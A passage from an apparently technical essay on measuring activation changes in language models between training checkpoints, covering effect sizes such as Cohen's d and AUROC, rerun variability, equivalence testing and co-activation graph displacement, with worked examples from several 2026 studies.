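|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw units | 2 | 6 | 3 times | How far apart are the two averages? |
| Base model's standard deviations | 1 | 3 | 3 times | How large is the gap compared with the spread before training? |
| Each checkpoint's own standard deviations | 1 | 2 | 2 times | How well does the projection separate the groups in each checkpoint? |
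| Fraction of the norm | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 times | How large is the gap compared with the whole activation? |

The first two rows always show the same growth, because dividing both gaps by the same number doesn't change their ratio. These rows matter, for example, to someone who still applies a threshold set on the base model to raw projections. The last row is closest to what the next block receives in a pre-norm model, since normalization removes the activation's length.

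If the doubling of the norm was only a change of scale, we should halve the later numbers before comparing, which gives a gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. On that scale, training widened the gap by half and reduced the standard deviation by a quarter. The gap therefore doubled when measured in each checkpoint's own standard deviations, because 1.5 / 0.75 = 2.

### The standard effect sizes

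Psychologists often divide a difference between means by a standard deviation, called the standardizer. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains the main versions of this standardized difference.

**Cohen's d** uses the pooled standard deviation of the two groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / √( ((n₁ − 1)·SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)·SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) )

Here M, SD and n are each group's mean, standard deviation and size. In the example, d is 1 before training and 2 afterwards.

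**Hedges' g** multiplies d by 1 − 3/(4(n₁ + n₂) − 9) because d tends to be too large in small samples. This lowers d by 4% with ten texts per group and by 0.04% with 1,000, so the correction rarely matters for activations.

**Glass's Δ** uses the standard deviation of the control group, or of the measurements before treatment. For two checkpoints, that means the base model's standard deviation.

The **paired version, d_z**, applies when the same texts go through both checkpoints. It divides the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. If scores vary equally in both checkpoints and have a correlation of r between them, then

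d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

where d is the average change divided by the ordinary standard deviation. In Lakens's example, ten pairs of film ratings average 8.7 and 7.7. If they come from different people, d is 1.13, but if each pair comes from one person, d_z is 1.50. The correlation there is 0.73, and it will often be higher between two checkpoints of one run. With r = 0.99, a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation gives a d_z of 0.71. A large d_z therefore shows that texts moved consistently, and they may not have moved far. For general reporting, Lakens prefers to divide by the average of the two ordinary standard deviations.

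The **probability of superiority** is the chance that a random trait text scores higher than a random neutral one. It equals the AUROC, which Braun defines in the same way for projected activations. If both groups are normally distributed, it is

Φ( (M₁ − M₂) / √(SD₁² + SD₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With equal standard deviations this simplifies to Φ(d/√2), so in the example it rises from 76% to 92%. For the film ratings it is 79%. Lakens's printed formula halves the sum of the variances, which would give 87%, but the result Lakens reports is the correct 79%. Lakens also gives a paired version, 93% here, which estimates how many people prefer the first film and is not an AUROC.

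The table shows which measures stay the same if something unrelated to the trait alters the trained checkpoint's scores.

| Measure | Constant added to every score | All activations multiplied by a constant | Any order-preserving change to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | yes | no | no |
| Gap ÷ typical norm | yes | yes | no |
| Cohen's d, Hedges' g | yes | yes | no |
| Glass's Δ (base standard deviation) | yes | no | no |
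| d_z for the change between checkpoints | no | no | no |
| Probability of superiority | yes | yes | yes |

Multiplying both checkpoints' activations by the same constant changes only the raw gap.

The last column matters for probes because researchers often convert a probe's score into a probability. The conversion keeps the texts in the same order but compresses differences among very high or very low scores. Raising the score from 0 to 2 increases the probability by 38 percentage points, whereas raising it from 4 to 6 adds only 1.6. The conversion can therefore change Cohen's d but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the texts.

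### When training changes the spread

If the gap stays at 2 and the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1, d doubles even though neither group's average has moved. The projection separates the groups better, but a researcher would be wrong to report that trait texts had moved further along the direction.

Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, describes an experiment by Buchner and Mayr in which older adults showed the larger simple effect but the smaller standardized one. People responded more slowly to sounds they had just ignored. The delay was 86 milliseconds for older adults and 53 for younger ones, but d was 0.58 for the older adults and 0.83 for the younger. Older adults' reaction times varied more, so the same delay produced a smaller d.

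Training can also increase the spread of scores by affecting some texts more than others. Suppose the gap and standard deviation both start at 2, and training raises the scores of half the trait texts by 4 and leaves the rest alone. The gap doubles to 4, but the trait texts' standard deviation rises to 2.8, so d increases only from 1 to 1.6. A histogram of the scores would show this uneven effect much better than any of these measures.

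Lakens recommends Glass's Δ when a treatment may have changed the standard deviation. With activations, a researcher should first divide by each checkpoint's typical norm, as in the default normalization for checkpoints of one run, so that a change of scale alone doesn't alter Δ. In the opening example, the effect then grows from 1 to 1.5. The gap measured in each checkpoint's own standard deviations is also worth reporting, as a measure of separation.

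### How the choice of texts changes d

The standardizer depends on the researcher's choice of texts as well as on the model. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1 on neutral texts written from one template and 4 on neutral texts from the web, a raw gap of 2 is two standard deviations with the first set and half a standard deviation with the second.

The choice of harmless comparison texts can greatly change the effect size. In Tsatsos, probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of about 0.67 to 0.87 when the harmless texts were requests that only sound dangerous, which corresponds to a d of about 0.6 to 1.6. When the harmless texts were ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998, or a d of about 2.2 to 4.1. Raw units wouldn't solve this problem, because changing the comparison texts changes the gap between the means as well as the spread.

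A related problem is that researchers often build test sets from clear examples, such as openly hostile and plainly friendly passages, and leave out middling cases. Baguley explains that sampling the extremes inflates a standardized effect, such as a correlation, but hardly affects the raw slope, here the increase in score per degree of hostility. A d computed from clear examples will therefore tend to overstate how well the direction works on ordinary text.

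Measurement noise also lowers d. If noise makes up half the variance of a single-token score, d is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 times its noise-free value. Averaging over many tokens could remove most of the noise and raise d by up to 41% without changing the raw gap. Two papers may therefore report different values of d for equal raw gaps if they use activations from different positions.

### The ceiling on AUROC

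AUROC can't exceed 1, so it stops responding once the groups are well separated. For normal distributions with equal spread, the numbers are:

| d | AUROC | Trait texts detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 6 | 0.99999 | 99.99% |

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) gives a formula for this flattening, in which AUROC's sensitivity to a small increase in separation is proportional to the normal density at d/√2. At d = 4, this sensitivity is about 1/55 of its value at d = 0. At d = 6, a test with 100 texts in each group will usually give an AUROC of exactly 1, so training that doubled the separation would seem to have no effect.

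Language models often reach this range. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.998 for Llama-3.1-8B from roughly block 12 to block 24, with a standard deviation below 0.005 between random seeds. An AUROC of 0.998 corresponds to a d of 4.1 and one of 0.993 to a d of 3.5, so separation could change considerably while the AUROC curve looks flat. The paper also reports the ratio of the distance between class averages to the spread within classes for two other models on a different dataset. That ratio levelled off too, so some of these plateaus are probably real.

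Tsatsos converts AUROC back into a separation with d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where d′ is the signal-detection name for d. Dividing the d′ of an old probe by the d′ of a probe trained on the new checkpoint gives the share of the available separation that the old probe keeps. If training only rotated the relevant direction by an angle θ, this share is cos θ. A 60° rotation would halve a separation of 4 but lower AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.92.

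This conversion is unstable when AUROC is close to 1, where an AUROC of 0.995 gives a d of 3.6 and one of 0.999 gives 4.4. It also assumes that the two groups' scores have the same spread, which *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports was false for its multiple-choice and free-form prompts. Calculating d directly from the scores avoids the conversion. When detection is the goal, researchers can also report how many trait texts a probe finds at a low false-alarm rate, as *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) does alongside AUROC.

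### Raw or standardized effects?

Baguley argues that psychologists should usually report differences in the original units. A raw difference doesn't depend on the variance, so noise, selective sampling and study design distort it less. Readers also learn more from it, because most researchers know that 2 points on a five-point scale is a substantial shift, whereas a d of 0.25 could be a large shift in a noisy sample or a small one in a uniform sample. Corrections for noise and selective sampling exist, but Baguley thinks researchers often apply them wrongly.

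Others recommend standardized effects when the units mean little to readers. An article in the magazine *The Psychologist* notes that psychologists often use measures specific to one study, and cites Grissom and Kim, who recommend reporting both raw and standardized effects even when the units are meaningful. According to the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*, the American Psychological Association usually prefers raw effects if their units mean something in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day.

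Raw projections, unlike cigarettes per day, have no meaningful unit. A researcher can double them by rescaling the residual stream without changing any output, so Baguley's argument about meaningful units gives little support to reporting them alone. But the objections to standard deviations still apply, and Baguley adds that standardizing can't make a comparison meaningful when the original units aren't.

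Papers should report each group's mean, standard deviation and number of texts in each checkpoint, plus the typical norm. Readers can then calculate nearly every measure above, though d_z also needs the correlation between checkpoints. The main result should use the unit that matches the claim, such as the checkpoint's own standard deviation for a claim about separation.

Sometimes a better unit is available, such as accuracy or the log-probability of an answer, which already have a fixed meaning. A researcher with anchor texts can also express a shift as a percentage of the distance between two known levels.

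### Do Cohen's benchmarks apply to activations?

Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels came from behavioural science, and Lakens calls them arbitrary. According to *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, Cohen said that the discipline and the research context should take precedence over these labels.

The right benchmark for an effect size varies widely even within one field. In American schools, pupils' reading improves by about 0.97 standard deviations between grades 1 and 2 but only 0.06 between grades 11 and 12. A teaching method with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would add about a tenth to the younger pupils' yearly gain and more than double the older pupils' gain.

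Nobody has calibrated Cohen's labels for activations, and they seem to fit badly. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, random directions separated two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of about 0.60. That corresponds to a d of 0.36, which is between "small" and "medium". In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature*, AUROCs for harmful requests exceeded 0.92 from the early layers onward in three of four model families. An AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a d of about 2, which counts as "huge" on one extension of Cohen's scale.

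Better benchmarks can come from the model under study. A researcher can compare the training effect with the gap between texts that clearly differ in the trait, the effect along random directions, or the shift needed to change behavior through steering. The guide also recommends deciding in advance on the smallest effect that would matter. For a monitor, this might be the shift that would double its false alarms.

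Recent papers still use the effect-size labels. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, tested whether language models can control their own activations. A model repeated a fixed sentence for 50 turns, and after each turn it received a score from a probe on its activations, which it had to maximize. They ran each sentence with the score rewarding one probe label and then the opposite one, and divided the difference in probe output by the pooled standard deviation over sentences to get d. Across probe outputs and the models' own reports, 45 of 120 comparisons were significant in the expected direction. Every d was below 0.5, which Aoki and colleagues interpret as a small effect with limited practical impact.

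In this study, d measures the effect of feedback relative to the variation between sentences. For sentiment, the researchers used only neutral sentences. Including enthusiastic and scathing ones would probably have increased the standard deviation, so the same shift would have had a smaller d. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore has no special meaning here. The inconsistent results across models and datasets are better evidence than this cut-off for the researchers' main conclusion that the models don't reliably control these activations.

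Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, measured questionnaire answers rather than activations. They instructed models to adopt personality traits and divided the change in each average score by 4, the range of a scale from 1 to 5. They call values of about 0.25, 0.50 and 0.80 small, medium and large, citing Baguley, who advises against such labels. A model that starts at the midpoint of 3 can move by at most 2 points, or 0.5, so its shift could never count as large. Raw projections have no fixed range to divide by, and the observed range would depend only on the texts with the highest and lowest projections.

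Fitz and colleagues also used Cohen's d to compare results under prompts for high and low conscientiousness. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, accuracies of 84.9% and 82.3%, a gap of 2.6 points, gave a d of 1.22, which they label "high". A gap of 4.6 points on questions about justice gave a d of only 0.40, which they label "mid". The standard deviations came from variation between prompt wordings and random seeds, so the smaller gap got the higher label because it was more consistent. The raw percentages are easier to understand than d.

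### Fixed reference samples and selected directions

A third approach expresses each projection as a z-score, its distance from a reference average in reference standard deviations. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, did this to study how attention heads affect later parts of a model under two different tasks. They computed

z = u · (h − h̄) / s

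where u is a unit direction, and h̄ and s are the mean activation and the standard deviation of projections over reference prompts. They kept all three fixed, so a difference between the tasks could not come from a changing standardizer. For two checkpoints, a researcher would take them from the base model, as with Glass's Δ.

What the reference sample contains still matters. Mohapatra and Bassett's sample covers both tasks, so s includes the distance between the tasks as well as the variation within each. If a reference sample contains two equally large groups separated by d within-group standard deviations, their gap in z-scores is

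d / √(1 + d²/4)

This is 0.89 when d is 1 and 1.79 when d is 4, and it always stays below 2. Mixing trait and neutral texts in the sample therefore creates a ceiling much like AUROC's, at least for the base model. Using only the neutral texts avoids this ceiling.

Some researchers also use d to choose the direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) calculates d between sentences in two languages along each of 150 principal components and keeps the component with the largest absolute value. This is a sensible way to find a direction, but d on the same sentences will be too high. With 100 sentences per language and no real difference, the largest of the 150 absolute values would typically be about 0.4. Wu and colleagues found a much larger overestimate with single neurons. In one model, neurons selected for responding to a concept had a d′ of about 6 on the original data but only about 2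 on new data, and for several concepts the result was worse than for made-up concepts.

### What an interval over texts describes

Aoki and colleagues calculate the standard error of d as

√( (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)) )

where n₁ and n₂ count sentences. In a follow-up, their largest d was 0.25. With 256 sentences in each condition, the 95% interval would be 0.08 to 0.42. The same sentences appear in both conditions, so a formula for paired data would suit better, as with invariance tests. With a correlation of 0.9 between conditions, it would give about 0.19 to 0.31.

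Bootstrapping is more flexible. The researcher resamples the texts with replacement, recalculates the effect, and repeats this thousands of times. Mohapatra and Bassett resampled whole groups of prompts that used the same invented names, because such prompts aren't independent. They had 128 prompts in 16 groups for most models. If the effects within a group had a correlation of 0.5, those prompts would contain about as much information as 28 independent ones, and resampling them individually would make the interval too narrow. The concept direction is also estimated from a sample, so refitting it in each round includes that uncertainty in the interval.

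These intervals estimate only how much the result would vary with other texts of the same kind. If every prompt follows one template, the interval applies only to prompts that follow that template.

They don't cover other models either. Baguley discusses a similar mistake that Clark identified in 1973. Psychologists treated participants as a sample from a population but treated the words in their experiments as if no others existed, yet generalized to language as a whole. An effect might explain 60% of the variance between participants but only 4% between words. Activation studies usually do the reverse, sampling many texts but treating one model as the whole population.

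Adding texts makes the interval narrower, but only an interval over training runs would include the variation between runs.

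## How large must a difference be before training gets the credit?

Training a model twice with the same recipe but different random seeds produces two different models. When a researcher compares a base model with one trained version of it, part of the difference comes from the recipe and part from chance, such as the order of the examples. Repeating the training shows how large the chance part is.

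Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) did this for three kinds of training in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates correct answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns to prefer the better of two answers; and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The SFT and DPO runs used LoRA, while GRPO changed all the model's weights.

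### The co-activation graph and the rerun band

Chen and colleagues described each checkpoint by which features tend to be active together. They ran 500 passages of general text through it and recorded the residual stream at the last token, at layers 14 and 22. Sparse autoencoders trained on the base model then represented each activation with 50 of 32,768 features. The link between feature i at layer 14 and feature j at layer 22 has the weight

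wᵢⱼ = average over texts of zᵢ · zⱼ

where z is a feature's activation. Only the 2,000 largest products in each text count. The 10,000 links with the largest weights, called edges, form the co-activation graph. The displacement between two checkpoints is

D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph)

If 300 of the 10,000 edges change, D is 1 − 9,700/10,300 ≈ 0.058.

The rerun band is the range of D across pairs of runs of the same recipe. A run falls outside the band if it is farther from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

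| Model and training | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
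| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

SFT changed about 300 edges in Qwen3-1.7B, but two SFT runs differed from each other by about 180. Much of the change therefore varies from run to run, which a single comparison with the base would not show. The SFT effect is still clearly larger than its run-to-run band, and it also appeared in measures that don't use a dictionary, including CKA. The DPO effect is at the edge of its band, with no consistent trend as training gets longer, and the GRPO effect is inside its band.

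GRPO taught the model its task, raising accuracy from 53% to about 89% on 100 held-out function-calling questions. A result inside the band doesn't show that training left the graph unchanged. Suppose every rerun changes the same 90 edges, plus another 90 that differ from run to run. Each run is then 180 edges away from the base, and any two runs are also 180 edges apart. No run falls outside the band, even though half of each run's change is a reproducible effect of training.

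Alternatively, many edges may simply lie close to the 10,000-edge cutoff, so that any small disturbance moves some of them in or out of the graph. The base model would then behave like another rerun. Slightly disturbing its weights and rebuilding its graph many times would help decide between these explanations.

### Signatures that training did not cause

Chen and colleagues also computed each statistic on the base model, using the same dictionary and texts, and credited training only with the change. This matched-base control removed an apparent effect of reinforcement learning on how concentrated the graph was. In the GRPO checkpoint, the top 1% of active layer-22 features received 42.9% of the total edge weight, but the figure was already 42.7% in the base model. The base model's concentration was real, since shuffling the weights among its edges lowered the figure to about 33%.

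A second statistic, the number of active features, could not have changed at all, because this dictionary always keeps exactly 50.

An early draft of the study also reported that concentration rose from 51.1% to 84.0% between the 1.7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. The first number came from a different, much smaller model, and the second used the top 1% of the whole dictionary instead of the top 1% of active features. With the whole-dictionary definition for both models, the share still rises from 71.1% to 84.0%, because the larger model's dictionary is twice as wide and 1% of it is 655 features instead of 328. With the top 1% of active features for both models, the share falls from 42.7% to 35.2%.

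Chen and colleagues also found that rebuilding the base model's graph on a different GPU architecture, with the same weights, texts and software, moved it by 0.037, about the distance between two SFT reruns. In their original analysis, the base graph came from one architecture and most of the trained models' graphs came from others. The number of DPO runs outside the band rose from 0 to 2 to 4 as training lengthened. When they built every graph on one architecture, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim of a trend. Comparing two identical copies, as Kassem and colleagues did, can't show how far apart two training runs would be.

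Even rounding can create a large effect. A weighted similarity between the graphs, stored to four decimal places, took only three different values among the GRPO reruns. The standard deviation of these values was therefore tiny, and dividing by it gave SFT a z-score of −30.7, which Chen and colleagues also withdrew.

Reblitz-Richardson withdrew a published finding because it depended on activation scale. A measure of how fragile a model's representations are had seemed to fall from 18.3 to 4.7 during later training. After normalization for activation scale, the measure was roughly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

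### Why four reruns cannot give a p-value below 0.2

The displacement of the main SFT run is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. Under a normal distribution the p-value would be tiny, but we can learn very little about the shape of the distribution from four runs. If we don't assume a shape, the number of runs limits how small the p-value can be.

If training changes the graph no more than rerunning the recipe does, the base and its k reruns are k + 1 interchangeable checkpoints. We call a checkpoint the odd one out if it is farther from every other checkpoint than any two of the others are from each other.

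There can be at most one odd one out. If A and C both qualified, take any third checkpoint G. Because A is the odd one out, the distance from A to G must be larger than the distance from C to G. Because C is the odd one out, the reverse must also hold, which is impossible. Each of the k + 1 checkpoints is equally likely to be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base is at most

1/(k + 1)

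With four reruns, the p-value can't go below 1/5 = 0.2, however large the effect. The six distances between these runs don't lower the limit, because they all come from the same four runs. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns that all fall outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, which were 0.057 to 0.064 from the base and 0.030 to 0.039 from each other. This gives a p-value of at most 1/21, or about 0.048.

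The null hypothesis is somewhat artificial because every run starts from the base model. The size of the gap and its replication on Llama are therefore more convincing than the p-value.

Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. After 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved farther from the base than all four DPO runs. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight runs SFT and the other four DPO, and only two of them put the four largest displacements in the same group, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. This is evidence that the two recipes differ, but not that the training objective caused the difference, because the SFT runs also used different data and a learning rate ten times as high.

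### Why more texts do not replace more runs

If k training runs are all measured on the same n texts, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√( σ²_run / k + σ²_text / n )

where σ_run is the standard deviation between runs and σ_text is the standard deviation of the effect between texts. Suppose these are 0.2 and 1. One run with 100 texts gives a standard error of 0.22, and increasing the number of texts to 10,000 lowers it only to 0.20. Four runs with 100 texts give 0.14.

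In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The uncertainty from the choice of questions was about ±3.4 points. With 100,000 questions it would shrink to about ±0.34, but the runs would still differ by nearly 8 points. Comparing runs with different seeds invalidated five conclusions that the researchers had already written down.

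They calculated how many runs each recipe would need to detect a difference Δ with 90% power at the 5% level:

k ≈ 2 · ((1.96 + 1.28) · σ_run / Δ)²

With a σ_run of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per recipe and detecting one of 3.2 points would take about 40, neither of which was feasible. These counts are rough, because σ_run was estimated from only three runs and its 95% interval extends from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

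Other measurements varied much less in the same three runs. Nearly all the reasoning was in Greek each time, and its typical length was between 132 and 152 words. The share of answers that ignored the requested format, however, ranged from 3% to 41%. The range across reruns for one statistic therefore can't be used for another.

A band from one training recipe also can't be used for another. When Chen and colleagues repeated SFT with all the weights trainable, the reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart, about three times as far apart as with LoRA. A full fine-tuning run could therefore fall well outside the LoRA band by chance. The SFT effect was also larger with full fine-tuning, at 0.308 to 0.319 from the base.

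### Could the measurement have detected a change?

A finding of no change is informative only if the measurement could have detected a change. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a known effect that the measurement should detect. In Chen and colleagues' study, SFT served as the positive control on general text.

Chen and colleagues also ran the analysis on function-calling prompts, where effects might be clearest because the models had trained on that task. But the GRPO runs differed from one another far more on these prompts, with a standard deviation about 25 times as large. The smallest shift the test could detect was 0.081, more than three times the SFT shift on general text (0.025). The test did not detect an SFT effect on the function-calling prompts either, so they draw no conclusion from GRPO's apparent lack of effect there.

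The measurement position can cause the same problem. At OLMo-3's last token before the reply, activations vary in few directions, and even known moral directions scored below the random baseline. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the corresponding position in GPT-OSS-20B also vary in few directions, but the known directions still scored above the baseline, at 0.53 against 0.48. A low effective dimension is therefore a warning sign that the test may fail, and scoring known directions at that position as a positive control shows whether it still works.

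A measurement may also be too close to its limit to show an effect. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted harmful content into Llama's processing of requests, the effect on refusal was erratic. The model already refused 83% to 100% of these requests, so the refusal rate could hardly rise. The same intervention had a consistent effect on the model's moral judgments, which showed that the intervention itself worked.

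Reblitz-Richardson calculated from the variance in saved results that no feasible number of prompts would settle the question. It is best to do this calculation before an experiment, and to report the smallest detectable effect alongside any finding of no change.

### Showing that a change is too small to matter

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that a nonsignificant result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too noisy to detect one. Equivalence testing can distinguish the two. The researcher first chooses a margin m based on the smallest effect that would matter, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out differences below −m and above +m. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely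 between −m and +m.

Suppose shifts smaller than 0.5 base-model standard deviations don't matter, and three training runs shift a projection by −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If the variation between runs is roughly normal, the 90% confidence interval for the average shift is −0.24 to 0.44, which is within the ±0.5 margin. With only the first two runs, the average shift would be zero, but the interval would be −0.63 to 0.63, so the equivalence test would fail.

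*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies the procedure to two kinds of probe. It averages the difference between them over seeds, treats each of ten models as one observation, and uses a margin of ±0.03. Counting models instead of texts is right for a claim about models in general. The margin is less convincing, because setting it at twice a tolerance estimated from data doesn't show that smaller differences are unimportant.

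Many equivalence claims have no margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none stated a margin in advance. In Singh's experiment, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics questions, but on 17.7% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong.

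Singh calculates that establishing equivalence within 2 points with 80% power would take 2,730 questions. That number is too low because both one-sided tests have to succeed. If the true difference is zero and each test has 80% power, both succeed only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% power overall would take about 3,780 questions.

Chen and colleagues planned an equivalence analysis for GRPO, but one run did not reach the required step, so they report only that they did not detect an effect on the graph.

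### When there is only one checkpoint

Small LoRA experiments take little compute to rerun. Chen and colleagues estimate that their main results took about 35 GPU-hours in total. Repeating just the DPO stage of Tulu 3, a public training pipeline for Llama-3.1-8B, two or three times would take more than that, because it uses 271,000 preference pairs. Developers usually release one checkpoint per stage, and few outside researchers can repeat the training of large models.

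In Tulu 3, the SFT stage moved the graph by 0.33 and the DPO stage moved it by a further 0.20. Two reinforcement-learning checkpoints, both trained from the DPO checkpoint, were 0.04 and 0.09 away from it and 0.10 from each other. Because the two used different algorithms and recipes, the distance between them doesn't show how much repeat runs of the same training would differ. Even if they had been repeat runs, two runs couldn't support a p-value below 1/3.

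Without reruns, a researcher can still accurately report that this SFT model's graph differs from the base model's by 0.33, and someone who plans to use this model may need to know nothing else. But a researcher needs reruns to claim that the recipe causes a displacement of this size. Later checkpoints from the same run can't replace them, because they share its seed and history. If the budget allows only a few extra runs, they are probably more useful than extra texts, since even two or three can show that an apparent effect is no larger than the differences between runs.

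### A changed graph is not a changed mechanism

Two networks, or two descriptions of one network, can look different and still do the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five Pythia models performing a copying task. A circuit here is a small set of connections between a model's components that is enough to do the task. Circuits found with rare tokens contained different connections from those found with common tokens, but each kind worked on the other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

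Repeating the search on tokens of similar frequency also produced different circuits, which means that much of the variation came from the search itself. As a positive control, Makou and colleagues trained small models that used two different mechanisms, and their tests did detect the difference.

Chen and colleagues looked for a changed mechanism in their SFT model. Of the edge weight that only SFT had removed, 63% had led to a single feature that responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. The causal connection to this feature was no weaker after training, although the features had become active together less strongly. When they removed the features at the other end of these edges, the number feature's activation rose by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the SFT model.

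A larger test used 4,816 new texts. Chen and colleagues took the layer-14 features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph, replaced their contributions with those from another text, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. With 10,000-edge graphs, the SFT model's predictions changed 12 times as much on average, or 3.5 times as much by the median, as when they replaced similar random features.

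To show that SFT had made them matter, the effect would have to be specific to the SFT model. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated

J = (SFT-only − base-only features, in the SFT model) − (SFT-only − base-only features, in the base model)

where each term is the change in predictions caused by replacing those features. A positive J would mean that the SFT-only features had gained importance relative to the base-only ones. It was −0.016 with 10,000 edges and −0.027 with 5,000, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. With 2,000 edges, the base-only features mattered less than random ones, so the test was invalid.

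The negative values are only about 5% as large as the effect of replacing the SFT-only features in the SFT model. In the 5,000-edge test, replacing these features changed the base model's predictions about as much as it changed the SFT model's. The base model was already using them, even though their edges were not among its strongest 5,000.
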